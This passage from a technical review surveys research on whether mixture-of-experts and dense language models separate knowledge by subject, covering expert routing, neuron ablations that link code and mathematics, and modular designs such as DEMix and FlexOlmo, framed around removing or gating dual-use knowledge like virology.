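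If the experts used in every domain hold general knowledge, their weights should be useful in other models. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *XPERT*. From each layer of OLMoE, they picked eight experts that were active often, and about equally often in every domain. From DeepSeekMoE, they took the shared experts. They used a tensor decomposition to extract what the chosen experts' weight matrices had in common, which came to about 1.25% of the source model's parameters. They resized the result and used it to initialise the feed-forward layers of dense models with 270 to 570 million parameters, then trained these models on 5 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on each task.

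The largest of these models averaged 54.1 on six tests of comprehension, common sense, law and medicine when it started from OLMoE's experts, compared with 51.8 from a random start and 52.4 when it learned by imitating OLMoE's outputs. On one set of written instructions, training from the expert weights for 2 billion tokens gave better results than training from a random start for 10 billion. The choice of experts also mattered. On four of the tests, the model averaged 51.7 when it started from the cross-domain experts, 50.2 from randomly chosen experts, and 49.4 from a random start. These differences are small, and models of this size barely exceed chance on some of the tests (about 27% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%). They still support the view that the experts used across domains hold something general, which a developer would want to keep when removing virology knowledge.

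### Routing by similarity

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, attribute such overlaps to the simplicity of the router, which only multiplies a token's vector, called its hidden state, by a matrix. They state in Proposition 1 that if two hidden states are close along the directions in which the data vary most, the router's scores for them are also close, apart from a small residual. Tokens with similar hidden states therefore tend to go to the same experts, regardless of subject.

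OLMoE's router reduces a hidden state of 2,048 numbers to 64 scores, so very different hidden states can get similar scores. In measurements on web text in five MoEs, similar states always had similar scores, but dissimilar states sometimes did too. On this account, a committee reflects something that texts on different subjects share, such as syntax, and that takes up a large part of their hidden states.

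According to Proposition 2, a router that balances the load across experts ignores whatever the tokens have in common. The proposition assumes that every hidden state is the sum of a part common to all tokens and a part specific to each. Unequal scores for the common part would push all tokens towards the same experts, so a router that balances the load has to give every expert the same score for it. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the softmax nor the choice of the top $k$, so the common part doesn't affect routing. The proof assumes small scores and considers the balancing penalty without the prediction loss, so real routers should show the effect only in part. The router of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did suppress the common direction in its later layers, but two models that balance their load without a penalty showed no sign of this.

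The proposition may also explain why Qiu and colleagues saw little specialisation by subject when they balanced the load within small batches. In a batch that contains only code, all the tokens share the property of being code, so the penalty trains the router not to route by it.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that which model wrote a solution affected its routing about as much as which problem it solved. They took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 questions from a mathematics competition and ran them through three MoEs. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts in each layer, enough to cover 80% of the routing, and compared the lists by Jaccard similarity. Solutions to the same question by different models overlapped by about 60%, no more than solutions to different questions by the same model. Repeated attempts by one model at one question overlapped much more. If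 experts specialised in content at a fine level, solutions to the same question should use the same experts even when different models wrote them.

All these solutions were to competition mathematics problems, so the result does not rule out differences between broad subjects. The same researchers found that a mathematical text and a general web page had less similar hidden states, and used less similar experts, than two texts from the same source.

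They also object that earlier audits, including the one that found standing committees, relied on short inputs such as MMLU questions, which have fewer than 100 tokens. Routing on a question poorly predicts routing on the answer. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly identical experts while the model was reading them, but the routing diverged once the model began to answer the question.

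In a pruning test, researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10%, but it rose substantially on text that included the answers. An audit of prompts alone can therefore miss experts that the model needs to write answers. The near-identical routing may occur only in models that begin every response with the same formal tokens, since a model without a reasoning stage showed nothing comparable.

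### Many unrelated features in one expert

Text contains far more fine-grained topics than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. Lasy and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. Under domain specialisation, an expert's topics are related and together make up a subject, as anatomy, diseases and surgery make up medicine. Under superposed specialisation, an expert's topics have little to do with each other.

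They tested the two hypotheses with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. For each expert the researchers found the 20 features that did most to get it selected. A language model described each feature in words, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all its features in one group, while 20 features picked at random would occupy

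$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

groups on average. The actual averages were 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. One expert served both C/C++ preprocessor directives and spices and herbs, and another served medical conditions and electronic components.

Experts were more coherent than random collections of features, but still closer to random than to covering a single subject. The margin over chance may be smaller than it looks, because the chance figure of 16.6 assumes groups of equal size and would be lower for unequal groups. However, the researchers counted each feature for only one expert, so an expert may have lost some of its most typical features to another expert, which would make its list look more mixed than its actual work.

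Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect superposed specialisation. One is crosstalk between features inside an expert. (They call it interference, but it arises while the network runs, not from training updates.) Two features can use the same neurons with little crosstalk if they rarely occur together, as with preprocessor directives and spices. Features of the same subject often occur together, so they would disturb each other if they shared neurons. Crosstalk is therefore lower when the router sends related features to different experts and groups unrelated ones.

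Their other reason is that a load-balancing penalty computed over only a few passages spreads each subject across all the experts. Balancing over large and varied batches should weaken this effect. The researchers did not train models to test either argument.

### The case for narrow experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more hopeful in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They agree that experts do not cover broad subjects, but argue that most have one narrow function that can be described in one sentence. Their examples include an OLMoE expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language, and a Qwen3 expert for the administrative geography of Iran.

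As part of their evidence, they trained classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, from the activations of only a few neurons in each of 12 models. A classifier using one neuron in an MoE expert often did nearly as well as one using many neurons, which was much rarer in dense models. OLMoE, with about 1 billion active parameters, did better than a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

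The comparison favours MoEs in two ways. For each concept, the researchers used the best expert in the whole model, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, while a dense model has only one feed-forward block per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so those tokens were already partly sorted.

To find out what whole experts do, Herbst and colleagues collected, for each expert, the 20 passages in which it contributed most strongly to the layer's output. One language model summed up the expert's function in a sentence. Another used that sentence to judge which of 20 new passages belonged to the expert, as half of them did. Most experts in the layers they examined scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect predictions.

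They also wrote new test sentences from the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the described expert was among the eight that most promoted the expected next word. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select it 80% of the time. The 80% figure means little, because OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts per token, so an average expert is unused on 87.5% of tokens.

Lasy and colleagues dispute the scores. When half the examples are positive, a judge that always says yes gets an F1 of 0.67. They repeated the test with 15 positive and 85 negative examples per expert, which lowers that baseline to 0.26, and required a closer match between description and passage. Descriptions from Herbst and colleagues' method then scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. On OLMoE, 19% of them were so narrow that they scored zero. Descriptions that combined many features for each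 expert scored 0.49 and 0.60, respectively.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because the methods sample different parts of an expert's work. The passages where an expert contributes most strongly show its strongest function, which may well be narrow. The features that lead to its selection show the whole range of its work. An expert can have a clear main function and many lesser ones, and Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that some mixing remains. Deleting an expert to remove its main function would therefore also remove its lesser ones. Lasy and colleagues similarly point out that an expert used heavily on Spanish text takes part in processing Spanish but may still spend most of its activity on other things.

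### Subjects located in neurons

An expert is itself a collection of neurons, between 512 and 1,536 of them in the six models studied by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. These researchers scored every neuron by its total contribution to the layer's output on a given body of text:

$$I = \lVert v \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(g(t)\, a(t)\big)^2}.$$

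Here $v$ is the neuron's output vector, $a(t)$ is its activation on token $t$, and $g(t)$ is the router's weight for the expert containing the neuron, which is zero if the router did not send the token to that expert.

The researchers used nine groups of documents covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. They split each group into halves and took the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer for each half. The two halves of a group shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model. Different groups shared 15% to 24%, compared with the 6.25% expected for random sets. Differences in vocabulary do not fully explain this contrast, because most of it remained when the researchers counted only the few tokens that occur in every group.

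For any given group, between 13% and 23% of experts contain 66% to 83% of the neurons that matter to that group alone. The same experts also hold neurons for other groups. An expert can therefore have a real preference for a subject even though the boundaries between subjects lie inside individual experts. This explains how some audits can find experts with such preferences while others find no boundaries between subjects.

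An ablation showed that the models depend on these neurons. Zeroing the top 10% for code reduced scores on two programming tests to at most 0.4% in all six models. Zeroing the top 10% for mathematics reduced scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from as much as 97% to about 1% or less. Zeroing a random 10% lowered scores by at most 16 points on any test.

This is not a double dissociation, because Zhou and colleagues tested each ablated model only on tasks from the subject whose neurons they had removed, and other subjects also use those neurons. A model that could no longer write any coherent text would also score zero on programming. The effect was smaller in medicine, the subject closest to dangerous biology. Accuracy on questions about medical research fell by 5 to 38 points in five models. It rose in the sixth because that model had answered "maybe" to nearly every question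 before the ablation and stopped doing so afterwards.

The format of the text mattered almost as much as its subject. Free-form and multiple-choice texts on the same subject shared only about 35% of their top neurons, averaged over several cut-offs. In Qwen3.5, zeroing the top neurons for free-form Chinese text lowered the score on a Chinese exam from 84% to 77%, while zeroing those for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered it to 37%. A developer who used exam questions to find the neurons for a subject could likewise miss many of those the model uses when writing about it.

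Which neurons matter most for a subject also changes during training. Between neighbouring checkpoints of OLMoE's pretraining, the ranking of experts by importance was almost constant, with a median correlation of 0.99. The ranking of individual neurons was less stable, at 0.94, and its changes accumulated until the rankings at the first and last checkpoints correlated at only 0.34. Because of this drift, a search for the neurons behind a subject has to use the finished model, although later training changed the ranking much less.

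### Switching off a subject by switching off an expert

According to Zhou and colleagues, 16% of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B have a disproportionate number of neurons for a given group of texts. These experts receive 40% of the router's assignments for that group and 14% of its assignments for the others. Deleting them would leave 60% of the group's usual routing in place and disrupt about a seventh of the routing for everything else. It would also leave attention untouched, and the next-best experts might take over part of the work.

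Choosing experts by how often the model uses them on the subject could work even less well. Suppose a developer ranks experts by their routing weight on virology questions and deletes the top few. If standing committees are common, those experts would also be the top few for law and history. The virology score would fall sharply, and anyone who didn't test the other subjects would think the deletion had succeeded. A better ranking would compare how much the model uses each expert on virology and on neighbouring subjects such as general biology, in long generated answers as well as exam questions.

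Deleting an expert makes more sense for a narrow function, such as closing LaTeX brackets, than for virology, provided that the developer also checks what else the expert does. Virology draws on many features, which the router may have scattered across dozens of experts along with unrelated ones. Deleting individual neurons is more precise, but it remains unclear how much this harms performance in other subjects and whether a little fine-tuning would restore the lost ability.

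## Dense models: removing code neurons harms mathematics

A dense model has no experts to delete, so a developer who wants to remove a subject has to find the neurons responsible. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for such neurons in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, none of which was designed to keep different kinds of knowledge separate. They found separate neurons for languages and for program code, but not for school subjects. Switching off the code neurons hardly affected ordinary text in English, Spanish or Chinese, but it badly damaged the models' ability to solve mathematics problems.

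### Measuring selectivity and damage

The researchers ran texts from $K$ domains through each model and recorded $M_{d,n}$, the average size of neuron $n$'s activation over all the tokens of domain $d$. The neuron's share for that domain is

$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'=1}^{K} M_{d',n}}.$$

A neuron that is equally active on all four domains has a share of 25% for each. A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on each of English, Spanish and Chinese has a share of 67% for code. Armstrong and colleagues counted a neuron as selective if its largest share exceeded 60%.

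As a causal test, they masked the 2% of all neurons with the highest share for each domain, setting their activations to zero. They left out the few neurons that are very active on everything. Masking any 2% of a model does some general harm. They therefore subtracted the harm from a random mask of the same size:

$$\Delta_{a \to b} = L_b(\text{mask for } a) - L_b(\text{random mask}).$$

Here $L_b$ is the loss on domain $b$. For school subjects, the researchers used accuracy on multiple-choice questions instead of loss.

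### Subjects that a probe can read but masking cannot remove

The four subject domains were quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. None of the three models' 939,008 feed-forward neurons had a share above 60% for any domain, and 99% had no share above 39%. Masking the top 2% of neurons for a domain lowered accuracy on that domain by an average of 12 to 18 points, depending on the model, and on the other domains by 3 to 8 points. Armstrong and colleagues call this pattern flat, which overstates how even the losses were, but no model lost more than 2.4 times as much on the masked domain as on the others. Masking the neurons for elementary science lowered accuracy on all four domains.

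A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could tell which subject a question belonged to with over 85% accuracy, even though removing a small set of neurons never took away the model's ability in that subject without much other harm.

A probe can identify a subject accurately from neurons that aren't specialised for it. Suppose that each of 1,000 neurons is slightly more active on biology than on history, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and that they vary independently. A probe that reads one neuron would identify the subject correctly 52% of the time, while a probe that adds up all 1,000 would be right 94% of the time. But each neuron is almost as active on history as on biology, so masking them would harm both.

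*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can also hold information the model never uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), zeroing neurons that predicted when a model would make things up changed how often it did so by only 0.2 percentage points. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in the middle layers of image models that count objects, the activations for image patches containing objects influenced the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. A good probe may help a developer detect virology questions, but it does not show which weights to delete.

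### Separate neurons for languages and code

The results were very different when the four domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and code. The table gives the damage as the increase in loss, measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. An increase of 1.82 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 1/6 of its former probability, and an increase of 3.37 nats means about 1/29.

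| Model | Neurons with a share above 60% | Mean damage to the masked domain | Mean damage to other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.14% | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65% | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84% | 3.37 | 0.006 |

A negative number means the mask did less harm than a random one. The largest effect was in Mistral, where masking the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats and the loss on English by 0.013.

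The masking results are more informative than the 60% threshold. The four masks barely overlapped, so together they covered about 8% of each model's neurons. At most 1.14% of neurons passed the threshold, which means at least 86% of the masked neurons did not. Finding no neurons above 60% for school subjects therefore does not by itself show that the subjects are inseparable.

### The damage to mathematics

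The code neurons look self-contained, judging by their effect on the other three domains. Armstrong and colleagues then tested the masked models on 150 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Neurons masked | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
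| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

GSM8K scores were 17.3, 24.0 and 16.0 points lower with the code neurons masked than with random neurons masked. The problems are in English, but masking the English neurons did less harm than masking the code neurons in every model.

Code and mathematics are entangled in these models, but the share could not show this because mathematics was not among the four domains. A neuron's apparent speciality depends on which domains are compared. If the neuron with a 67% share for code is just as active on mathematics, adding mathematics as a fifth domain lowers its share for code to 40%, and it no longer counts as selective.

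The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the test had only 150 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 4 points, and the researchers used only one random mask. That mask raised Qwen's score from 30.7% to 36.0%, probably by chance. The researchers measure Qwen's loss from this higher score and call the result conservative, but this makes the damage look larger. Compared with the unmasked models, removing code neurons lowered Qwen's score by 12.0 points, Llama's by 32.0 and Mistral's by 22.7. Losses this large in all three models are unlikely to be noise, although smaller effects, such as Llama's 10-point loss from the Chinese mask, could be.

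In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link between code and mathematics in Qwen3-4B, a stronger model. They ranked neurons by how consistently each contributed to its layer's output on code or mathematics, and skipped those that also ranked high on Wikipedia text. They then switched off the top 1% in each feed-forward layer.

| Neurons switched off | Programming (MBPP+) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) |
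|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 94.4 | 81.4 |
| Code | 3.2 | 85.4 | 82.4 |
| Mathematics | 70.2 | 29.0 | 77.8 |

This is close to a double dissociation, although switching off the neurons for one subject still lowered performance on the other by 9 to 12 points. Leaving the general-purpose neurons on may have reduced this effect, and so may masking half as many neurons as Armstrong and colleagues did. The effects on perplexity were similar. Switching off the code neurons raised it by 77% on code, 24% on mathematics and 3% on Wikipedia text.

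However, benchmark scores can exaggerate what a model has lost. When Wang, Liu and colleagues switched off only five neurons per layer, without excluding general-purpose neurons, the model's score on one programming benchmark fell from 83.5% to zero. Its score on another fell only from 82.3% to 74.3%, so it could evidently still program.

Whether a deletion appears to harm only the target skill also depends on which other skills the researchers test. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) deleted weights that mattered for mathematics but not for general language tasks. The models could no longer do mathematics, while their scores on reading comprehension and general knowledge fell about as much as after random deletions. Neither test requires a model to write code, a skill that the other results suggest the deletion could also have harmed.

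### Why code and mathematics share neurons

Code and mathematics both involve arithmetic, which may explain part of the overlap. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same sums as symbols, word problems and Python code. They found the neurons that most affected the answer in each format and kept those common to all three formats. Switching off only these neurons sharply weakened the correct answer in every format, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

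Another experiment used arithmetic problems that a model solved in Python but got wrong in symbols. Copying the common neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and at least 80% of the multiplications. However, these neurons are in the later layers, where a probe can often already read the answer, so the transfer may have copied the finished answer instead of repairing the calculation. The study also covers only single operations on whole numbers, whereas GSM8K problems need several steps.

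Shared neurons do not mean a model must learn code to learn mathematics. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) pretrained MoE models on a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, with and without standalone programs. They replaced the programs with more text from the other domains to keep the amount of training the same. Without the programs, the models were much worse at programming, but their GSM8K scores changed little and their scores on harder mathematics improved.

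Presumably a model trained without code learns arithmetic from other texts, whereas a model trained with code uses some of the same neurons for code and arithmetic. The harm from deleting neurons is therefore a poor guide to the harm from filtering code out of the training data, which may be much smaller. This conclusion is limited because the researchers kept documents that mix code with explanations, and some of the text that replaced the code was mathematics. Code can also help with mathematics in later training. Across 3,331 fine-tuning experiments, *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that disrupting the structure of the code examples lowered performance on mathematics.

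### Does separation follow the vocabulary?

Armstrong and colleagues argue that separable neurons form only where the training texts already used different tokens. Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, so training on Chinese mainly updates neurons that are hardly used for English. Biology and physics questions share most of their words and grammar, so training on them updates largely the same neurons.

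Programming languages fit this explanation. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) found that separate neurons are harder to find for C# and Java, which closely resemble other languages. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) found that pruning separates Python from other code less well than it separates code from general text. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025) reports preliminary tests on Llama-3.1-8B that switched off neurons an existing method had labelled Python-specific based on their activity. The share of Python problems solved fell from 46.3% to 42.8%, but the share of JavaScript problems fell further, from 40.9% to 26.0%.

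The claim that separation forms *only* there is harder to defend. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They paired each problem with a near-copy that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 with 86 + 16. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the two answers and selected the top 0.1% for each task. They then replaced these neurons' activations with those from the near-copy. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind and by 2.5% on tasks of other kinds.

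Arithmetic and code again shared many neurons, but physical and social reasoning relied on largely different ones, even though both sets of problems were in ordinary English. The two topics differ in vocabulary (materials and objects in one, people and feelings in the other), but GPT-2, a smaller and older model that could not solve the reasoning tasks, showed no such separation. This suggests that neurons can also separate by the computation they perform. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) also found that neurons for particular cultures were largely independent of those for languages, and that switching off one culture's neurons did little harm to the model's performance on other cultures.

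The domain share would probably miss this kind of separation because it averages over all tokens. For example, suppose technical terms make up 5% of the tokens in biology questions, and a neuron has an activation of 1.0 on those terms and 0.1 on everything else. Its average activation is 0.145 on biology and 0.1 on each of the other three subjects, so its biology share is only 33%. The measure favours domains in which nearly every token is distinctive, as the explanation also predicts.

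Even natural languages separate less cleanly in other studies. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) chose neurons in LLaMA2-7B by their contribution to the output. Masking the Vietnamese neurons lowered accuracy on Vietnamese reading questions from 37% to 22%, but also on English exam questions from 46% to 35%, as much as masking the English neurons did. For languages with plenty of training text, *Language Arithmetics* (2025) had to push the neurons to negative values because setting them to zero was not enough to produce the intended effect.

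The choice of test may explain some of the disagreement. Armstrong and colleagues measured how well a model predicts Chinese text, while Le and Li used multiple-choice questions, which a model answers with a single letter. Armstrong and colleagues found Spanish and Chinese neurons concentrated in the final layers, so these neurons may do more to produce words in those languages than to store knowledge. In that case, masking them could stop a model from writing Chinese while leaving it able to give the same information in English.

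Armstrong and colleagues also don't know what their models were trained on. They attribute the different effects of the Chinese mask on GSM8K to the amount of Chinese mathematics presumably in each model's training data. But Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was probably trained on the most, and it lost only 1.3 points, while Llama lost 10. A direct test would be to train several models on texts whose vocabularies overlap to different degrees and compare the neurons that form. Even if the explanation is right, it applies only to ordinary training, since gradient routing can give a subject its own weights even when it shares vocabulary with other subjects.

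## Experts trained separately and merged: DEMix, FlexOlmo and BAR

Ordinary training rarely divides a model by subject in a way developers can use. Developers can instead create the divisions themselves, labelling the training text by domain and giving each domain its own expert. Researchers have worked on this idea since 2021, first to make training cheaper, then to let organisations contribute private data, and most recently to update a model's skills, including its refusal of harmful requests, one at a time. The designs differ mainly in how much the experts still share.

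### DEMix: one expert per labelled domain

*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) replaced each feed-forward layer of a transformer with eight experts, one for each source of text: news sentences, computer science papers, court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news articles, Reddit comments and product reviews. During training, each document's label determines which expert processes it, so every token of a court opinion goes to the legal expert without a learned router. Attention and the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network) are shared and trained on all eight sources.

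Separate experts helped small models most. With 125 million parameters active per token, DEMix had a lower average perplexity than a dense model trained on the same balanced mixture (18.4 against 19.9). With 1.3 billion, the dense model was slightly better (13.6 against 13.8). The largest DEMix model predicted computer science papers better than an ordinary dense model did (12.2 against 13.5), but it did worse on web pages, news articles and Reddit. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that these three domains overlap more with others and so gain more from shared parameters.

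Fixed labels also hurt on unfamiliar text. On eight new kinds of text, such as tweets and contracts, the best single expert had an average perplexity of 21.1, while a dense model trained on balanced data had 17.1. The researchers closed this gap by mixing the experts. If $x$ is the text so far, expert $j$ receives the weight

$$g_j = \frac{p(x \mid j)\, p(j)}{\sum_i p(x \mid i)\, p(i)},$$

where $p(x \mid j)$ is the probability that the model gives the text when it uses expert $j$, and $p(j)$ is a running estimate of how common that domain is. Experts that have predicted the text well so far thus count for more. The mixture also reached 17.1, at the cost of running several experts. A later design, EMO, avoids fixed labels by letting groups of experts form by document.

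Gururangan and colleagues also tested removing experts from the smallest model. Disabling a domain's expert raised the average perplexity on that domain from 18.2 to 28.5, close to the 30.6 of a model retrained without the domain. Most of what the model had learned about a domain was therefore in that domain's expert. But in six of the eight domains, the model with the expert disabled still did better than the retrained one. The shared attention and embeddings had learned from every domain, so the researchers do not guarantee that removing an expert removes all of its domain's content.

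### Fragmentation without a shared core

DEMix assumes that every domain has enough text to train an expert. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested DEMix on domains of very different sizes. They were comparing it with GRAM, their method for putting dual-use knowledge in removable modules. They used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, were each a separate domain, and the other 44 formed a single core domain. All the experts were the same size.

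The researchers measured performance as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.25 means the model's final loss matched the loss of an ordinary dense model after a quarter of its training. DEMix scored 0.25 on the core topics and 0.18 on the special topics whose experts were available. Models trained on filtered data scored 0.96 on both.

Roland and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a shared core, a feed-forward block that is active on every token. A story about aliens needs the same grammar, everyday words and plot structure as a story about a school. DEMix is the clearest case of fragmentation because its alien expert has to learn these from alien stories alone, which make up only a few per cent of the data.

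DEMix also scored only 0.26 on the topics whose experts were unavailable, compared with 0.78 for data filtering. But the model had learned little about any topic and did no better on the ones it was supposed to keep, so the low score is not evidence that DEMix removes capabilities better than data filtering.

The 44 core topics had most of the stories and still scored only 0.25, so a shortage of text can't fully explain the results. Roland and colleagues also blame the equal sizes of the experts, because the 44 topics shared an expert no larger than the one for alien encounters. The test used a model of only 26 million parameters, so it doesn't show how severe the problem would be in a large model.

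### Branch-Train-MiX: copies of a finished model

One way to avoid this fragmentation is to start from a pretrained language model. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues at Meta (2024) made three copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and trained one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then built an MoE whose experts were the feed-forward layers of the three copies and the original model. They averaged the copies' attention weights and trained the merged model on 80 billion tokens from all the sources.

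The copies lost much of what they had learned before. The code copy's score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58.5 to 29.9. Transfer between mathematics and code was one-sided, as it often is between languages. Training on mathematics raised the score on a programming test from 12.8 to 25.0, but training on code lowered the score on school mathematics from 14.7 to 12.0. The code copy cannot benefit from the mathematics data while the copies train separately.

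The merged model recovered the lost knowledge and averaged 47.9 across five test categories, compared with 44.5 for a dense model trained on the same data. Much of that advantage probably comes from the MoE's larger capacity, since an MoE trained jointly from the start scored 47.3 with slightly more computation. Separate training also needs less communication between processors, so the researchers could train on twice as much data for the same cost.

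The experts' labels were a poor guide to their use. In the merged model, problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics test, went mostly to the code expert and the original Llama-2 expert. Without load balancing, the router hardly used the code expert. Deleting the mathematics expert would therefore leave in place much of what the model uses for school mathematics.

### FlexOlmo: a frozen common model

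Branch-Train-MiX needs all the data in one place for its last stage. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed this requirement so that a hospital or a publisher could contribute to a model without handing over its text, and could withdraw later. FlexOlmo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, and works as follows:

1. A developer trains a dense model on public text and gives a copy to each data owner.
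2. The owner turns the copy into an MoE with two experts, both starting as the public feed-forward layers. One expert stays frozen, along with attention and all the other shared weights. The owner trains the other expert, and its row of the router's weight matrix, on private text.
3. The owner sends back the trained expert and its router row, and keeps the text.
4. The developer puts all the experts into one MoE and stacks their router rows into a single matrix.

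Each owner trains a new expert alongside the same frozen public expert and attention layers, so experts trained by different owners remain compatible. When Shi and colleagues left out this coordinated training, the average score of a version with four experts fell from 46.7 to 38.8, and its mathematics score from 51.5 to 19.3.

Merging the routers is harder because each owner's row was trained only against the public row. Suppose that for a token in a mathematical text, the public row gives a score of 1.0, the mathematics row 1.6 and the news row 1.1. The news row scores above the public row because the owner of the news data had no mathematical text with which to train it to score low. FlexOlmo therefore adds a negative bias to every private expert's score. With a bias of −0.2, the mathematics expert still scores highest at 1.4, while the news expert drops to 0.9, below the public expert.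 In the experiments, the bias raised the average score from 45.8 to 46.7.

As an optional last step, the developer can tune the merged router on public documents that resemble each owner's data, which raised the score further, to 47.8. According to *DistMoE* (2026), FlexOlmo's router training still falls short when the model has to work across all domains, possibly because the public row is never trained on public text.

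Shi and colleagues used their own data collections to stand in for those of private owners. In the smaller experiment, the four experts covered public text, mathematics, educational text and code. The table compares FlexOlmo with MoEs trained jointly on all the data.

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
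| Joint MoE, same computation, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint MoE, same data, twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

Neither comparison isolates how much performance is lost by training experts separately, because one joint model had less data and the other had more computation. The clearest sign of a loss is on code, where even the joint model with half the data did better. The dense model trained only on code also scored higher, at 22.4, so the merged model did not gain all the programming ability that the code data could provide.

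The full version of FlexOlmo has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active per token. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, against 42.4 for the public model. The experts may be larger than necessary. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaced them with low-rank versions, similar to LoRA adapters, and kept or improved most benchmark scores with a third of the memory.

### What opting out removes

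To withdraw an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's expert and its router row, with no further training. This gives a stronger guarantee than DEMix, because the owner's text never updated attention or any other shared weight. The optional router tuning is a small exception. It adjusts every row using public documents that a classifier chose because they resembled the private data, so the remaining rows may keep a trace of what that data was like.

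When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news articles and changed little on other tasks. But the guarantee covers only an owner's data, not the ability that the data supports. The public model scored 76.0 on news writing even though the researchers had filtered news articles out of its training text. The full model scored 80.7, so the news expert can account for only a small part of that ability. The gap was much larger in mathematics, where the public model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5.

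The same applies to dangerous knowledge. A developer could train a virology expert and give it only to approved laboratories, but this restricts access only if the public model contains little virology knowledge. The developer would first have to filter virology out of the public data, and the separate expert could then add it back for those laboratories.

A shared expert can also reveal some of the text it was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematical documents and had them continue each one ten times. FlexOlmo nearly reproduced 0.7% of the documents, compared with 1.6% for a dense model trained on the mathematics data and 0.1% for a model that had never seen it. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differentially private training, which mathematically limits how much any one example can affect the weights. *MetaMoE* (2026) objects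 that the router also exposes the average embedding of the owner's documents, but that average is only the starting value of the router row, and training changes the row before the owner shares it.

### BAR: separate experts for post-training

After pretraining, developers train a model in further stages to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse harmful requests. FlexOlmo's experts went through only pretraining. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to the later stages in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, using a method called BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route). They started from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model already fully trained as a chat assistant, and added experts for mathematics, code, tool use (writing calls to external programs) and safety.

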